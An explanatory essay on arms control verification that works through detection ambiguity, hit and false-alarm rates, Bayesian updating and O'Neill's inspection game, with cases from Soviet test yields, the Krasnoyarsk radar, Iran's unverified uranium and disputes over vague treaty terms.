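# What Remote Sensing and Monitoring Can Establish About Compliance When the Rule or the Event Is Unsettled

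## From a sensor reading to a finding of compliance

Governments that sign an arms control agreement need a way to check that the other side keeps it. They do much of this from a distance, with satellites, infrared cameras and seismometers, and some of it on the ground, with inspectors and exchanged lists of weapons. Proposals for agreements on artificial intelligence would add electricity readings and records from chips and data centres. In every case, someone has to judge whether a party is complying, and a measurement alone is not enough to decide that.

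If thin cloud blurs a satellite image of a forest clearing, analysts may be unable to tell whether the long shapes in it are missile launchers or logging trucks. A sharper image would probably settle the matter. In the early 1980s, by contrast, the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and nobody disputed its existence or location. Washington called it a violation of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles and allowed new radars of this type for early warning only on a country's periphery, facing outward. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, recount the Soviet defence that the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and that in any case the site complied under Moscow's definition of "periphery". A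 sharper image could not have settled what that term meant, though the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation.

There are five steps from the words of an agreement to the parties' response to a finding. Negotiators write a rule that limits something. Sensors and inspectors collect data. Analysts infer from the data what happened. Someone then applies the rule to what the analysts inferred, and the parties respond by asking questions, protesting, retaliating or letting the matter drop. Errors can enter at any step, and to an outside observer an error at one step can look much like an error at another.

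Specialists distinguish *monitoring*, which is collecting and analysing data that bear on an obligation, from *verification*, which is judging from monitoring and other evidence whether a party is complying. Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, defines the two terms in nearly this way and places the judgment at the political level. Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues, in *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age*, also reserve "verification" for policy judgments about compliance. Gleason (2024) and SIPRI's *Verification*, a mid-1980s book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, use the word more loosely, to include gathering data. The narrow sense has a clear advantage because it separates the question of what the other side did from the question of whether the rule forbids it, and a government can be right about one and wrong about the other.

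### The rule and the data

Analysts work out what compliant forces look like from the treaty's text, so every later step depends on that text. Podvig and Woolf cite the 1988 Senate testimony of Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to the Reagan administration, on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of US and Soviet missiles. Nitze thought the treaty was verifiable partly because its inspections were thorough and partly because its wording was clear. Earlier agreements were less clearly worded, and Podvig and Woolf write that many of the early US-Soviet compliance complaints came from vague or ambiguous treaty language.

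*Remote sensing* is gathering information about a place or an activity from a distance. Diplomats use the term *national technical means* for the satellites and other remote sensing systems that a state runs itself to monitor another state's compliance without entering its territory. US-Soviet treaties protected national technical means without listing them. Krepon, writing for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, traces the protection back to the ABM Treaty and its companion agreement of 1972. Gleason (2020) quotes the version in the 2010 New START treaty, which requires each side to use its national technical means in a manner consistent with international law, not to interfere with the other side's, and not to conceal things from them in ways that impede verification. He finds substantively the same wording in five earlier agreements.

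Ulrich and colleagues call the missing definition intentional and say it gave the parties useful flexibility over which technical methods counted. It also protected secrets, because satellites supplied a good part of what Washington knew about the Soviet Union, and a list of permitted devices would have revealed American capabilities. But it left the boundary between legitimate monitoring and spying unsettled. A state may not hide its missiles from legitimate national technical means, but it may still camouflage them against ordinary spying, and SIPRI's book reports frequent disputes over the boundary between the two.

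*Cooperative measures* are the declarations, data exchanges, inspections and installed equipment that the monitored party agrees to. The examples in SIPRI's book include agreed databases of weapons and sealed seismographs on the other side's territory that send readings back by satellite. Advance notice is also a cooperative measure. Under the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, European states, the United States and Canada had to announce any military manoeuvre in Europe involving more than 25,000 troops, so that nobody would mistake an exercise for a threat.

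The instruments record physical quantities and do not directly measure purpose or legality. An optical satellite records light reflected from the ground, from which analysts work out shapes, sizes and positions. An infrared sensor records heat. On an early-warning satellite, it detects the exhaust plume of a rising missile, and processing turns the signal into figures for temperature, speed and altitude. A seismometer records ground shaking.

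Two treaties of the 1970s illustrate this limitation. One capped underground nuclear weapon tests at 150 kilotons, and the other applied the same cap to individual nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. A weapon test and a peaceful explosion produce much the same seismometer trace if their yield, depth and surrounding rock are similar. The purpose of an explosion determined which treaty applied, so the drafters relied on a cooperative measure, requiring the party planning a peaceful explosion to announce it beforehand.

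Most collection errors are failures to observe something. High-resolution satellites take pictures only on command, of areas chosen in advance, and cloud or camouflage can block their view. Inspectors may visit the wrong site, or the right site on the wrong day. Ifft concludes that an international body may know enough to say that one state is in noncompliance and still have to be careful about certifying that another state complies.

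### From inference to response

Once the data are in, analysts have to work out what caused them. SIPRI's book defines a *false alarm* as an event that sets off the process as a violation would but has an innocuous or irrelevant source. There were many during the Cold War, and Ifft recalls overzealous enforcers who mistook earthquakes for nuclear explosions and pipeline fires for attempts to blind satellites.

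Every way of getting rid of false alarms has a drawback. If analysts raise the threshold at which a signal counts, they miss some real violations as well as excluding false ones. SIPRI's book illustrates this with intercepted communications, where a monitoring system typically picks out certain key words, or certain pairs of sender and receiver, and ignores the rest. A narrower list makes the relevant messages easier to spot, but an important message may go unread. Alternatively, analysts can keep sensor sensitivity high and filter out false signals later, which takes more time and skill the further those signals get through the analysis.

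Analysts can check an ambiguous reading against other evidence. If a satellite registers what might be the flash of a nuclear test in the atmosphere, weather, seismic and radiological records may support or contradict that interpretation. Analysts can also ask the other party, which SIPRI's book considers an excellent method that governments use too rarely. Even so, the best available answer is often a probability. SALT II, a 1979 US-Soviet treaty that never came into force, forbade raising the throw-weight of an existing intercontinental missile (roughly, the load it can deliver) by more than 5 per cent. Although this limit was precise, the book suggests that the techniques of the day might have established a change of that size with only about 50 per cent confidence. How far a reading should move such a probability depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the reading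 is if a violation occurred than if it did not.

Even when analysts agree about what happened, someone still has to decide whether it was a violation. Under the US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties, each government analysed the data and reached its own conclusion about the other. They could argue privately in a joint commission, but no outside body ruled on compliance. Ifft notes that a team of inspectors in the field may identify an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly because a compliance judgment may require information that no inspector on the spot could have.

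Careless wording can make a statement of fact sound like a finding of violation. Most listeners will hear an accusation in the claim that a country has the "capability" to make biological weapons, but Ifft points out that this is true of any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry. Such a claim may be correct, but it is a mistake to treat it as if it met the terms of a prohibition. A government can also misread the text of a rule, or interpret it generously for itself and strictly for a rival. According to SIPRI's book, people generally agree fairly easily on what the evidence shows but find it far harder to agree on what it means. Part of that difficulty is political, since by this stage officials are also weighing how much the suspected breach matters to national security.

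A government can also respond wrongly, either by punishing a false alarm or by letting a real breach pass, sometimes on purpose, because a public accusation would expose an intelligence source. How much doubt it should tolerate before acting is a question about standards of adequate verification, which sensor data cannot answer. The strength of a response does not track the military importance of the breach either. Podvig and Woolf judge the Krasnoyarsk radar unsuitable for directing a missile defence and its military significance questionable, yet the Reagan administration pursued the matter in full force. The administration had legitimate questions about Soviet compliance elsewhere, and it was also defending its own missile defence programme, which the ABM Treaty did not allow.

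### Monitoring since New START expired

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). The treaty had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and had allowed each up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear weapons facilities. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026), the pandemic halted inspections in 2020, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted them further, and both countries came to rely largely on their own intelligence. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the regular exchange of data also stopped that year.

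New START's expiry changed less in practice than the date suggests, but it changed a great deal in law. It ended the right to inspect, the treaty's ban on interfering with satellites or concealing weapons from them, and the numerical limits themselves. American satellites can still photograph Russian missile silos, and analysts can still count them, but with no limit left to comply with, the count is only intelligence.

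New START has no successor. Two days after it expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal under which Washington and Moscow would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the limits and that Washington had declined a dialogue in current conditions. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks. A day later Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said in Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) that there were no grounds to speak of starting a formal dialogue, either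 with Washington alone or among the three.

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that the United States and Russia still carry out risk-reduction measures they negotiated during the Cold War. They have agreed to notify each other before certain missile launches, and each keeps a risk reduction centre open around the clock for urgent messages. These arrangements lower the chance that one side mistakes a test for an attack. They do little to show how many warheads a particular missile carries, which is hard to see from above and which New START inspectors used to check on site.

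Remote sensing is the obvious way to fill part of the gap in nuclear inspections. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes verifying nuclear arms control through "Cooperative Technical Means". According to Exchange Monitor's *Remote sensing could help fill void in nuclear inspections, report says* (2025), the proposal includes a role for both government and commercial imagery. Any such scheme would still need a rule to check the imagery against, and analysts and officials to reach a finding from it.

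Doubt about that finding can come from three sources. *Detection ambiguity* is doubt about what happened, because the evidence is weak or incomplete. *Rule ambiguity* is doubt about whether a known act is prohibited, because the rule's meaning is vague, undefined or disputed. An *undetermined event* is one that the facts up to the time of observation do not settle, such as an unfinished act or a use nobody has decided on.

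## Doubt that comes from poor detection

Of the three sources of doubt, only detection ambiguity can be reduced by better instruments. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) used "ambiguity" to mean one treaty partner's uncertainty about the facts of the other's compliance when the detection system is imperfect. He treated "semantic fuzziness in the treaty language" as a separate matter. Someone who knew everything that had happened would have no ambiguity in O'Neill's sense. If the only possibilities are compliance and violation, this ambiguity is greatest when each has a probability of 50 per cent.

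In the decade before O'Neill wrote, American officials had asked for as little ambiguity as possible. In 1981 Eugene Rostow, then director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, promised to seek provisions that would keep ambiguous situations to a minimum. O'Neill thought this was a dangerous slogan because no available technology could guarantee certainty, and opponents of arms control could use the demand to block worthwhile agreements.

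He also compared a 1987 Reagan administration report, which listed twelve Soviet violations or likely violations, with a reply from the Arms Control Association, a private group that favoured such treaties. By his count, six of the twelve disputes were mainly about facts, two were about treaty language, two were about both and two were about neither. Weak evidence therefore played a part in most of the disputes, although the count does not measure how much each one mattered.

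### Hits, false alarms and the curve between them

A monitoring system's *hit rate* is the probability that it signals a violation when one has occurred. Its *false alarm rate* is the probability that it signals a violation when none has occurred. Officials have sometimes quoted only the hit rate. In 1979 the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, described a scale on which American intelligence agencies rated verification "high confidence" if it would detect a violation at least 90 per cent of the time. O'Neill points out that anyone can score 100 per cent on such a scale by announcing a violation every time, however thin the evidence. The false alarm rate would then also be 100 per cent, because every compliant state would be accused.

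The two rates rise and fall together because both depend on how much evidence analysts choose to require. A seismic network might have a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. Requiring stronger signals might lower the rates to 60 and 2 per cent, while accepting weaker ones might raise them to 97 and 30 per cent. O'Neill calls the plot of hit rate against false alarm rate for every possible threshold an *identification curve*. Engineers call it the receiver operating characteristic.

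The curve begins at zero on both axes, where analysts never raise an alarm, and ends at 100 per cent on both, where they always do. A worthless system's curve is a straight diagonal between those corners, because the system raises alarms equally often whether or not anyone has cheated. A useful system's curve bows above the diagonal, and a perfect system's would climb straight to 100 per cent hits before the first false alarm.

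The curve's slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio of evidence that only just meets the threshold there. The curve therefore flattens as analysts accept weaker evidence, and each extra hit comes with more false alarms. In the imaginary network, relaxing the strict threshold to the usual one raises the hit rate by 30 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 8. Relaxing it again raises the hit rate by 7 points and the false-alarm rate by 20.

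Better instruments let analysts detect more violations with fewer false alarms, whereas changing the detection threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, gives the threshold of a seismic system as an example of a decision that makes verification more or less effective. The right threshold depends on how a government weighs a missed violation against a false accusation, which is a political choice.

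Seismologists can draw the curve from records of real explosions and earthquakes, although O'Neill cautions that nobody was trying to hide those explosions. For most arms limits, the evidence includes human judgment as well as instrument readings, and he suspects the curve is more useful in those cases for clarifying ideas than for making decisions.

### From an alarm to a probability

Knowing both rates is still not enough to say how likely a violation is once the alarm has sounded. That also depends on the *prior*, the probability an analyst gave to a violation before seeing the evidence. Bayes' rule combines them:

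**odds of a violation after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio of the alarm**

The odds are the probability of a violation divided by the probability of compliance, so a 20 per cent prior means odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate. For the imaginary network at its usual threshold, that is 90 divided by 10, or 9. Multiplying the prior odds by 9 gives odds of 9 to 4, so the probability of a violation after an alarm is 69 per cent.

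Counting cases gives the same answer. In 10,000 situations like this one, there would be 2,000 violations, and the network would catch 1,800 of them. In the other 8,000 it would raise 800 false alarms. So 1,800 of the 2,600 alarms, or 69 per cent, would be genuine. A reader who took the 90 per cent hit rate as the chance that an alarm was genuine would be far too confident.

Analysts with different priors will draw different conclusions from the same alarm. An analyst who thought a violation 5 per cent likely before the alarm should now think it 32 per cent likely, while one who started at 50 per cent should now be at 90 per cent. O'Neill stresses that both may be reasoning correctly, since a prior can rest on real experience of the other government's aims and political culture. Only much stronger evidence would bring their estimates close together. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 would raise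 them to 98 and 99.9 per cent.

### Why a better system can leave more doubt

Suppose the government replaces its network with one that has a hit rate of 99 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, so that the likelihood ratio of an alarm is 99. If the prior probability of a violation stayed at 20 per cent, an alarm would now raise it to 96 per cent. But suppose the other side knows about the new network and mostly stops cheating, so that the prior falls to 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99. An alarm would then raise the probability of a violation only to 50 per cent, where the government is most uncertain, even though the new network is much better.

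The government is nevertheless far better off. In 10,000 situations there would now be 100 violations, and the network would catch 99 of them and raise 99 false alarms. Missed violations would fall from 200 to 1 and false alarms from 800 to 99. Alarms would sound in only about 2 per cent of situations, down from 26 per cent.

This example assumes the fall in the prior. O'Neill's main contribution was a game-theoretic model that derives such a fall from both sides' choices. In the model, one state, the Inspectee, decides whether to cheat. Another, the Observer, decides how much evidence it will require, looks at the evidence, and either accuses or keeps quiet. The Observer knows everything about the Inspectee's preferences except how much successful cheating would be worth to it, which the Observer treats as a random quantity. O'Neill then looks for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where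 neither side would gain by changing its own strategy alone.

In his main example the evidence is a single indicator that reads either "guilty" or "innocent". The Inspectee gets 0 for complying, −1 if it cheats and the Observer accuses it, and some amount A between 0 and 1 if it cheats without being accused, with every value of A equally likely. If *h* is the chance that an accusation follows a violation, the Inspectee does better on average by cheating when (1 − *h*) × A is greater than *h*, or equivalently when A is greater than *h*/(1 − *h*).

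With the poorer indicator, *h* is about 0.32 and the cut-off for A is 0.467, so the Inspectee cheats 53 per cent of the time. With the better one, *h* rises to about 0.47 and the cut-off to 0.884, so the Inspectee cheats only 12 per cent of the time. In each case, the Observer's prior probability of cheating equals the Inspectee's cheating rate.

| O'Neill's main example | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
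|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" reading if there is a violation | 30% | 76% |
| "Guilty" reading if there is none | 20% | 10% |
| Probability of a violation before any reading | 53% | 12% |
| Probability of a violation after a "guilty" reading | 63% | 50% |
| Probability of a violation after an "innocent" reading | 50% | 3% |
| Observer's expected benefit | 0.73 | 0.89 |

The Observer with the improved indicator accuses after only 62 per cent of "guilty" readings. If it always accused, no Inspectee in this example would find cheating worthwhile, so every "guilty" reading would be a false alarm. The Observer would then have no reason to accuse, and cheating would become worthwhile again. The equilibrium lies between these extremes, where a "guilty" reading leaves the Observer indifferent between accusing and staying silent.

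The probability of a violation after a "guilty" reading is exactly 50 per cent because of the payoffs O'Neill chose. The Observer gets 1 for leaving a compliant partner in peace, 0 for any accusation and −1 for missing a violation, so it loses 1 by wrongly accusing and 1 by wrongly keeping quiet. If it lost three times as much by missing a violation as by making a false accusation, the same equations would give a probability of 25 per cent.

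The extra doubt also appears only after a "guilty" reading. By the table's figures, the Observer with the original indicator gets an "innocent" reading about three-quarters of the time, and each one leaves it only 50 per cent sure of compliance. With the improved indicator, it falls to 50 per cent only after a "guilty" reading, which happens about 18 per cent of the time, and is otherwise nearly certain of compliance. The result is a good reason to reject the rule that the best verification system is the one with the most conclusive alarms, but not a reason to expect better systems to leave governments more uncertain in general.

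O'Neill designed the model to clarify the structure of the problem and says it is not for numerical prediction. In the model, only one side can cheat, and there are no minor or partial violations. The Observer cannot hedge an accusation or ask a question first. O'Neill concedes that single-indicator tests are unrealistic and uses them to prove that an effect can occur.

O'Neill also rejects the assumption, made in some earlier models, that the Observer can commit in advance to accusing at a certain threshold. A government would gain from such a commitment if it could make it believable. But keeping it might mean wrecking a treaty over evidence the government itself did not believe, and O'Neill sees no mechanism that would force it to do so.

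The assumption that matters most for satellites is that the Inspectee knows how good the system is. A secret improvement cannot deter anyone, and governments keep much of the capability of their national technical means secret. If Washington had secretly installed the better network in the invented example, the prior probability of a violation would have stayed at 20 per cent, and an alarm would have raised it to 96 per cent. Alarms would have been more convincing than if the Inspectee had known about the network, and there would have been many more violations to find.

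Deterrence does not always improve, even when both sides know about the new system. In another of O'Neill's examples, the better indicator works best for a cautious accuser, so the Observer becomes more cautious. Its false alarm rate falls from 24 to 10 per cent, while its hit rate hardly changes. The Inspectee expects more caution and cheats slightly more often, 14.3 per cent of the time instead of 12.5. Both sides prefer the new arrangement. O'Neill compares it to a treaty provision for drilling at the site of every suspicious seismic event to look for radioactivity, which would nearly eliminate false alarms but still miss some explosions.

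### The size of Soviet nuclear tests

One of the six factual disputes on O'Neill's list concerned the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped weapon tests at 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. The limit was clear and the explosions were not in doubt, so the dispute was about their size.

American analysts estimated the yield from the strength of the seismic waves that reached distant stations. Any such estimate has random error. As O'Neill observes, a 150-kiloton explosion might by chance produce an estimate of 200 kilotons, so the estimate means little until analysts know how much the method's estimates vary. More stations and better averaging reduce that variation.

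Systematic error was a harder problem. The United States had learned to convert seismic magnitude into yield mainly from its own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic waves' energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on older, colder rock that transmits the waves more efficiently. An explosion there produced a stronger distant signal than an equal explosion in Nevada, so the Nevada formula would overestimate its yield unless corrected.

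Suppose, in round numbers, that magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield, and that the Soviet site adds 0.3 to the magnitude of any explosion. An analyst using the Nevada formula would overestimate every Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A lawful test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 377 kilotons. Adding more seismometers would not help, because each would contribute the same error to the average.

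Analysts needed a Soviet explosion whose yield they knew independently. The treaty's protocol provided for an exchange of calibration data, but only after both countries had ratified the treaty, and the United States had not ratified it partly because of doubts about verification. The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment provided independent yield measurements without waiting for ratification. In August Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk. Both explosions were planned to yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. Each team lowered a cable into a hole close to the explosive. The expanding shock wave crushed the cable, and the rate at which it shortened indicated the yield. Distant seismometers recorded the same explosions.

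Once seismologists allowed for the local geology, their estimates of the Soviet explosion's yield were close to the on-site measurement and below the limit. The result supported the lower yield estimates that many seismologists had defended for earlier Soviet tests. One explosion could not establish the yield of every earlier test, some of which were in different rock, but it let analysts check the formula they applied to all of them. In 1990 the two governments agreed on a new protocol with on-site measurement of larger tests, and the treaty entered into force that December.

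The remedy worked because the dispute was over a physical quantity and each government let the other's scientists in to measure it. The signals recorded near China's Lop Nor test site in 2020 pose a harder problem because both what the event was and what the test ban means are in question.

### Iran's uranium after June 2025

Detection can also become more ambiguous when cooperation ends, even if the instruments are as good as before. *Telemetry*, the data that a missile radios back during a test flight, was an early example. According to *Technology and politics*, a chapter of SIPRI's book, the Soviet Union began encrypting its telemetry in the mid-1970s, and even the most powerful computer cannot read a message encrypted with a one-time key. Collecting more of the signal with a larger antenna would not have solved this problem.

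The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, lost inspection access in Iran in 2025. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and later withdrew its inspectors. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

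Until then the IAEA's figures had been precise. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) put Iran's total stock of enriched uranium at 9,874.9 kilograms as of 13 June 2025. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kilograms. The agency based the estimate on Iran's declarations, earlier inspections and the plants' operating records.

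The figure has not changed since, because it is for a single day in 2025. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the IAEA's latest report, dated 13 November 2026, says that inspectors still cannot verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms, or of 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that more than a year earlier the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of this uranium, meaning an unbroken record, kept up with seals, cameras and repeated visits, that material an inspector once counted is still where it was. He wrote that the agency could not rule out diversion, which is different from concluding that it had occurred.

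Satellites have filled only a little of the gap. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that commercial images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. Trucks might have been moving uranium out, but crews clearing damage or guarding the entrance would also produce traffic. Unless analysts can say how diversion traffic would differ from other traffic, the likelihood ratio of the traffic as evidence of diversion is not far above 1, and sharper images of the same trucks might add little. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused.

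Inspectors know even less about a new enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan. They planned their first visit for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors did visit Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr in September 2026, but that visit provided evidence about the fuel there and little about the missing 60 per cent uranium.

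Iran told the agency that talks on restarting inspections could not resume while the American president was threatening further attacks. On 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Whether Iran must admit inspectors under threat of attack is a legal question that finding the uranium would not answer. But inspectors could largely establish where the uranium is and how much there is if they were let in.

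If they found all 440.9 kilograms, most of the doubt would be gone, but they might not recover everything. If they found 400, they would have to work out whether bombing had destroyed or buried the rest or someone had removed it, which would be difficult after months without cameras or seals.

### When silence is evidence

Monitors usually find nothing, and governments then have to decide how much comfort to take. Bayes' rule covers this case too. The likelihood ratio of silence is the chance of silence if there was a violation, divided by the chance of silence if there was none:

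**likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − hit rate) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate)**

For the first imaginary network, with rates of 90 and 10 per cent, the ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.9, or one-ninth. A 20 per cent prior means odds of 1 to 4, which silence reduces to 1 to 36, a probability of just under 3 per cent. Silence from this network is good evidence that no violation occurred, because a violation would probably have triggered the alarm.

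If the hit rate were only 15 per cent, perhaps because the relevant activity is underground, and the false alarm rate were still 10 per cent, silence would lower the probability from 20 to just 19 per cent. If nobody is looking, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the probability unchanged. Similarly, an "innocent" reading from O'Neill's original indicator lowers the probability of a violation from 53 to 50 per cent, while one from the improved indicator lowers it from 12 to 3 per cent.

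Repeated searches can make up for a low hit rate, but only if their failures are independent. Five independent inspections that each have a 30 per cent chance of finding a violation, and never produce a false alarm, would all miss it about 17 per cent of the time. If all five found nothing, a 20 per cent prior probability of a violation would fall to 4 per cent. If all five covered only declared buildings and the violation was in an undeclared one, the later inspections would add nothing.

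The strength of the evidence when monitors detect nothing therefore depends on what they are looking for. In October 2026 Grossi said there were no signs that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its bombed nuclear facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Large construction work is hard to hide from satellites, so the lack of signs is fairly strong evidence that Iran was not rebuilding the plants above ground. It is much weaker evidence that the uranium was not moved, since a few hundred kilograms could leave in ordinary trucks.

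The absence of reported violations is even weaker evidence of compliance at sites that Iran has never declared. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access to information and places. The IAEA says it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material or activities until Iran applies the protocol again.

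## Doubt that comes from unsettled rules

Inspectors with free access to Iran's nuclear sites could remove most of the doubt about its uranium, but no amount of access would have settled the dispute over the rocket that North Korea launched on 13 April 2012. North Korea had announced the launch four weeks earlier, and nobody denied that it happened. The United States said the launch broke North Korea's February promise to stop launching long-range missiles. North Korea said the rocket was meant to put a satellite into orbit and that the promise therefore did not apply.

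Doubt of this sort is rule ambiguity, and it can arise in several ways.

### How a rule can be unclear

Philosophers call a word vague when it has clear cases but no sharp boundary. The ABM Treaty, for example, used the word "periphery" to say where new early-warning radars could go. A radar on the coast is on the periphery and one in the middle of a continent is not, but nobody can say how far from the border the periphery ends. Negotiators can reduce the vagueness by setting a number, such as 100 kilometres, although they may then have to argue about how to measure it. Even a numerical limit can depend on a vague term. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but Podvig and Woolf call its definition of a cruise missile's range capability "rather vague".

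A treaty may also leave a term undefined, as the 1996 nuclear test ban does with "nuclear explosion". This causes problems only when someone does something that ordinary usage of the term does not clearly cover.

In other disputes, the parties interpret the rule differently, and each interpretation may be precise. One party may read a ban on "long-range missile launches" as covering rockets that carry satellites, while another does not. Defining "long-range" to the nearest kilometre would not help, because the dispute is about what counts as a missile launch.

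Finally, negotiators sometimes leave wording open on purpose, as they did with the term "national technical means", often because some party would not have signed a clearer text. The vagueness is part of the agreement, and a government that later insists on a clear definition may find that the parties never agreed on one.

Careful drafting cannot remove every such doubt. The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that ordinary descriptive words have what he called *open texture*. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) explains this to mean that, however tightly people define an expression, there will always be possible cases, perhaps remote ones, where there is no right answer about whether it applies. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* lists some of Waismann's extravagant examples, including a gigantic cat and a friend who disappears. A word can have open texture even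 if it has never caused any difficulty.

The INF Treaty of 1987 defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up mainly by aerodynamic lift. Russia later complained that American armed drones broke the treaty, and the United States denied it. The definition fits a drone well enough, but a drone can return and land, and the negotiators probably did not have such a weapon in mind.

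Waismann gave two reasons why nobody can conclusively verify a statement about the physical world. A description of an object is never complete, and concepts have open texture. These reasons correspond roughly to missing evidence and unsettled rules. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises him for not properly separating points about meaning from points about knowledge. A government judging compliance has to separate them, since it would use satellites to gather missing evidence but lawyers to interpret an unsettled rule.

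The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule against vehicles in a park plainly applies to cars, but it is unclear whether it applies to roller skates. According to Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, Hart considered open texture an advantage because it lets people interpret a rule reasonably in situations its drafters could not have foreseen.

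Whether a rule's vagueness is an advantage depends on who interprets the rule. In *Vagueness in Law* (2000), Timothy Endicott argues that legal systems cannot do without vague rules and that the law therefore gives no definite answer in some cases. A court must still find for one side, and people then know how the rule applies. The US-Soviet treaties had no court, and their consultative commissions could settle a meaning only if both governments agreed.

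### The complete-facts test

Parties to a dispute often say that a rule is unclear when they actually lack evidence, and sometimes they blame missing evidence when the rule is unclear. One way to tell the difference, called here the *complete-facts test*, is to consider whether an observer who knew every fact to date, including private records and intentions, would know if the rule was broken.

An observer who knew the yield of each Soviet nuclear test in the 1970s and 1980s could tell whether it complied by comparing the yield with the 150-kiloton limit. If an early-warning radar stood 150 kilometres inside a large country's border, an observer could know its position to the metre and what its builders were thinking, and still might not know whether it was on the "periphery". Such doubt can also arise because an event is unfinished, but this radar is complete and working, so the doubt comes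 from the rule.

The observer reads the treaty as a good lawyer would, with the whole negotiating record but no special insight into what the words mean. This makes the test fairly strict. Two governments may argue in public over a word whose meaning their negotiators agreed in private, and the observer would know from the minutes that one of them was bluffing.

The argument that better sensors cannot always settle compliance has three premises:

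1. Sensors report facts about what happened.
2. Whether an act is a violation depends on those facts and on what the rule means.
3. Those facts do not always fix what the rule means.

Perfect sensing can therefore leave compliance unsettled, though many rules are clear enough for the case at hand. Critics are most likely to reject premise 3.

Suppose analysts think it 80 per cent likely that a state carried out a certain act, but lawyers disagree about whether the treaty prohibits it. A well-informed person would put the chance of a tribunal deciding that it does at 60 per cent. The probability of a violation is then 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 per cent.

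| What the government learns | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 48% |
| The act occurred | 60% |
| The act did not occur | 0% |
| The rule prohibits the act | 80% |
| The rule permits the act | 0% |
| The act occurred and the rule prohibits it | 100% |

Perfect sensing would move the probability of a violation to either 60 per cent or zero. Most of the possible gain comes well before the sensors are perfect. An alarm from the seismic network, with a likelihood ratio of 9, would raise the probability that the act occurred from 80 to 97 per cent, and the probability of a violation from 48 to 58 per cent. An alarm from the improved network, with a likelihood ratio of 99, would raise the probability of a violation to just under 60 per cent, so the government would have paid for a gain of less than 2 percentage points after an alarm.

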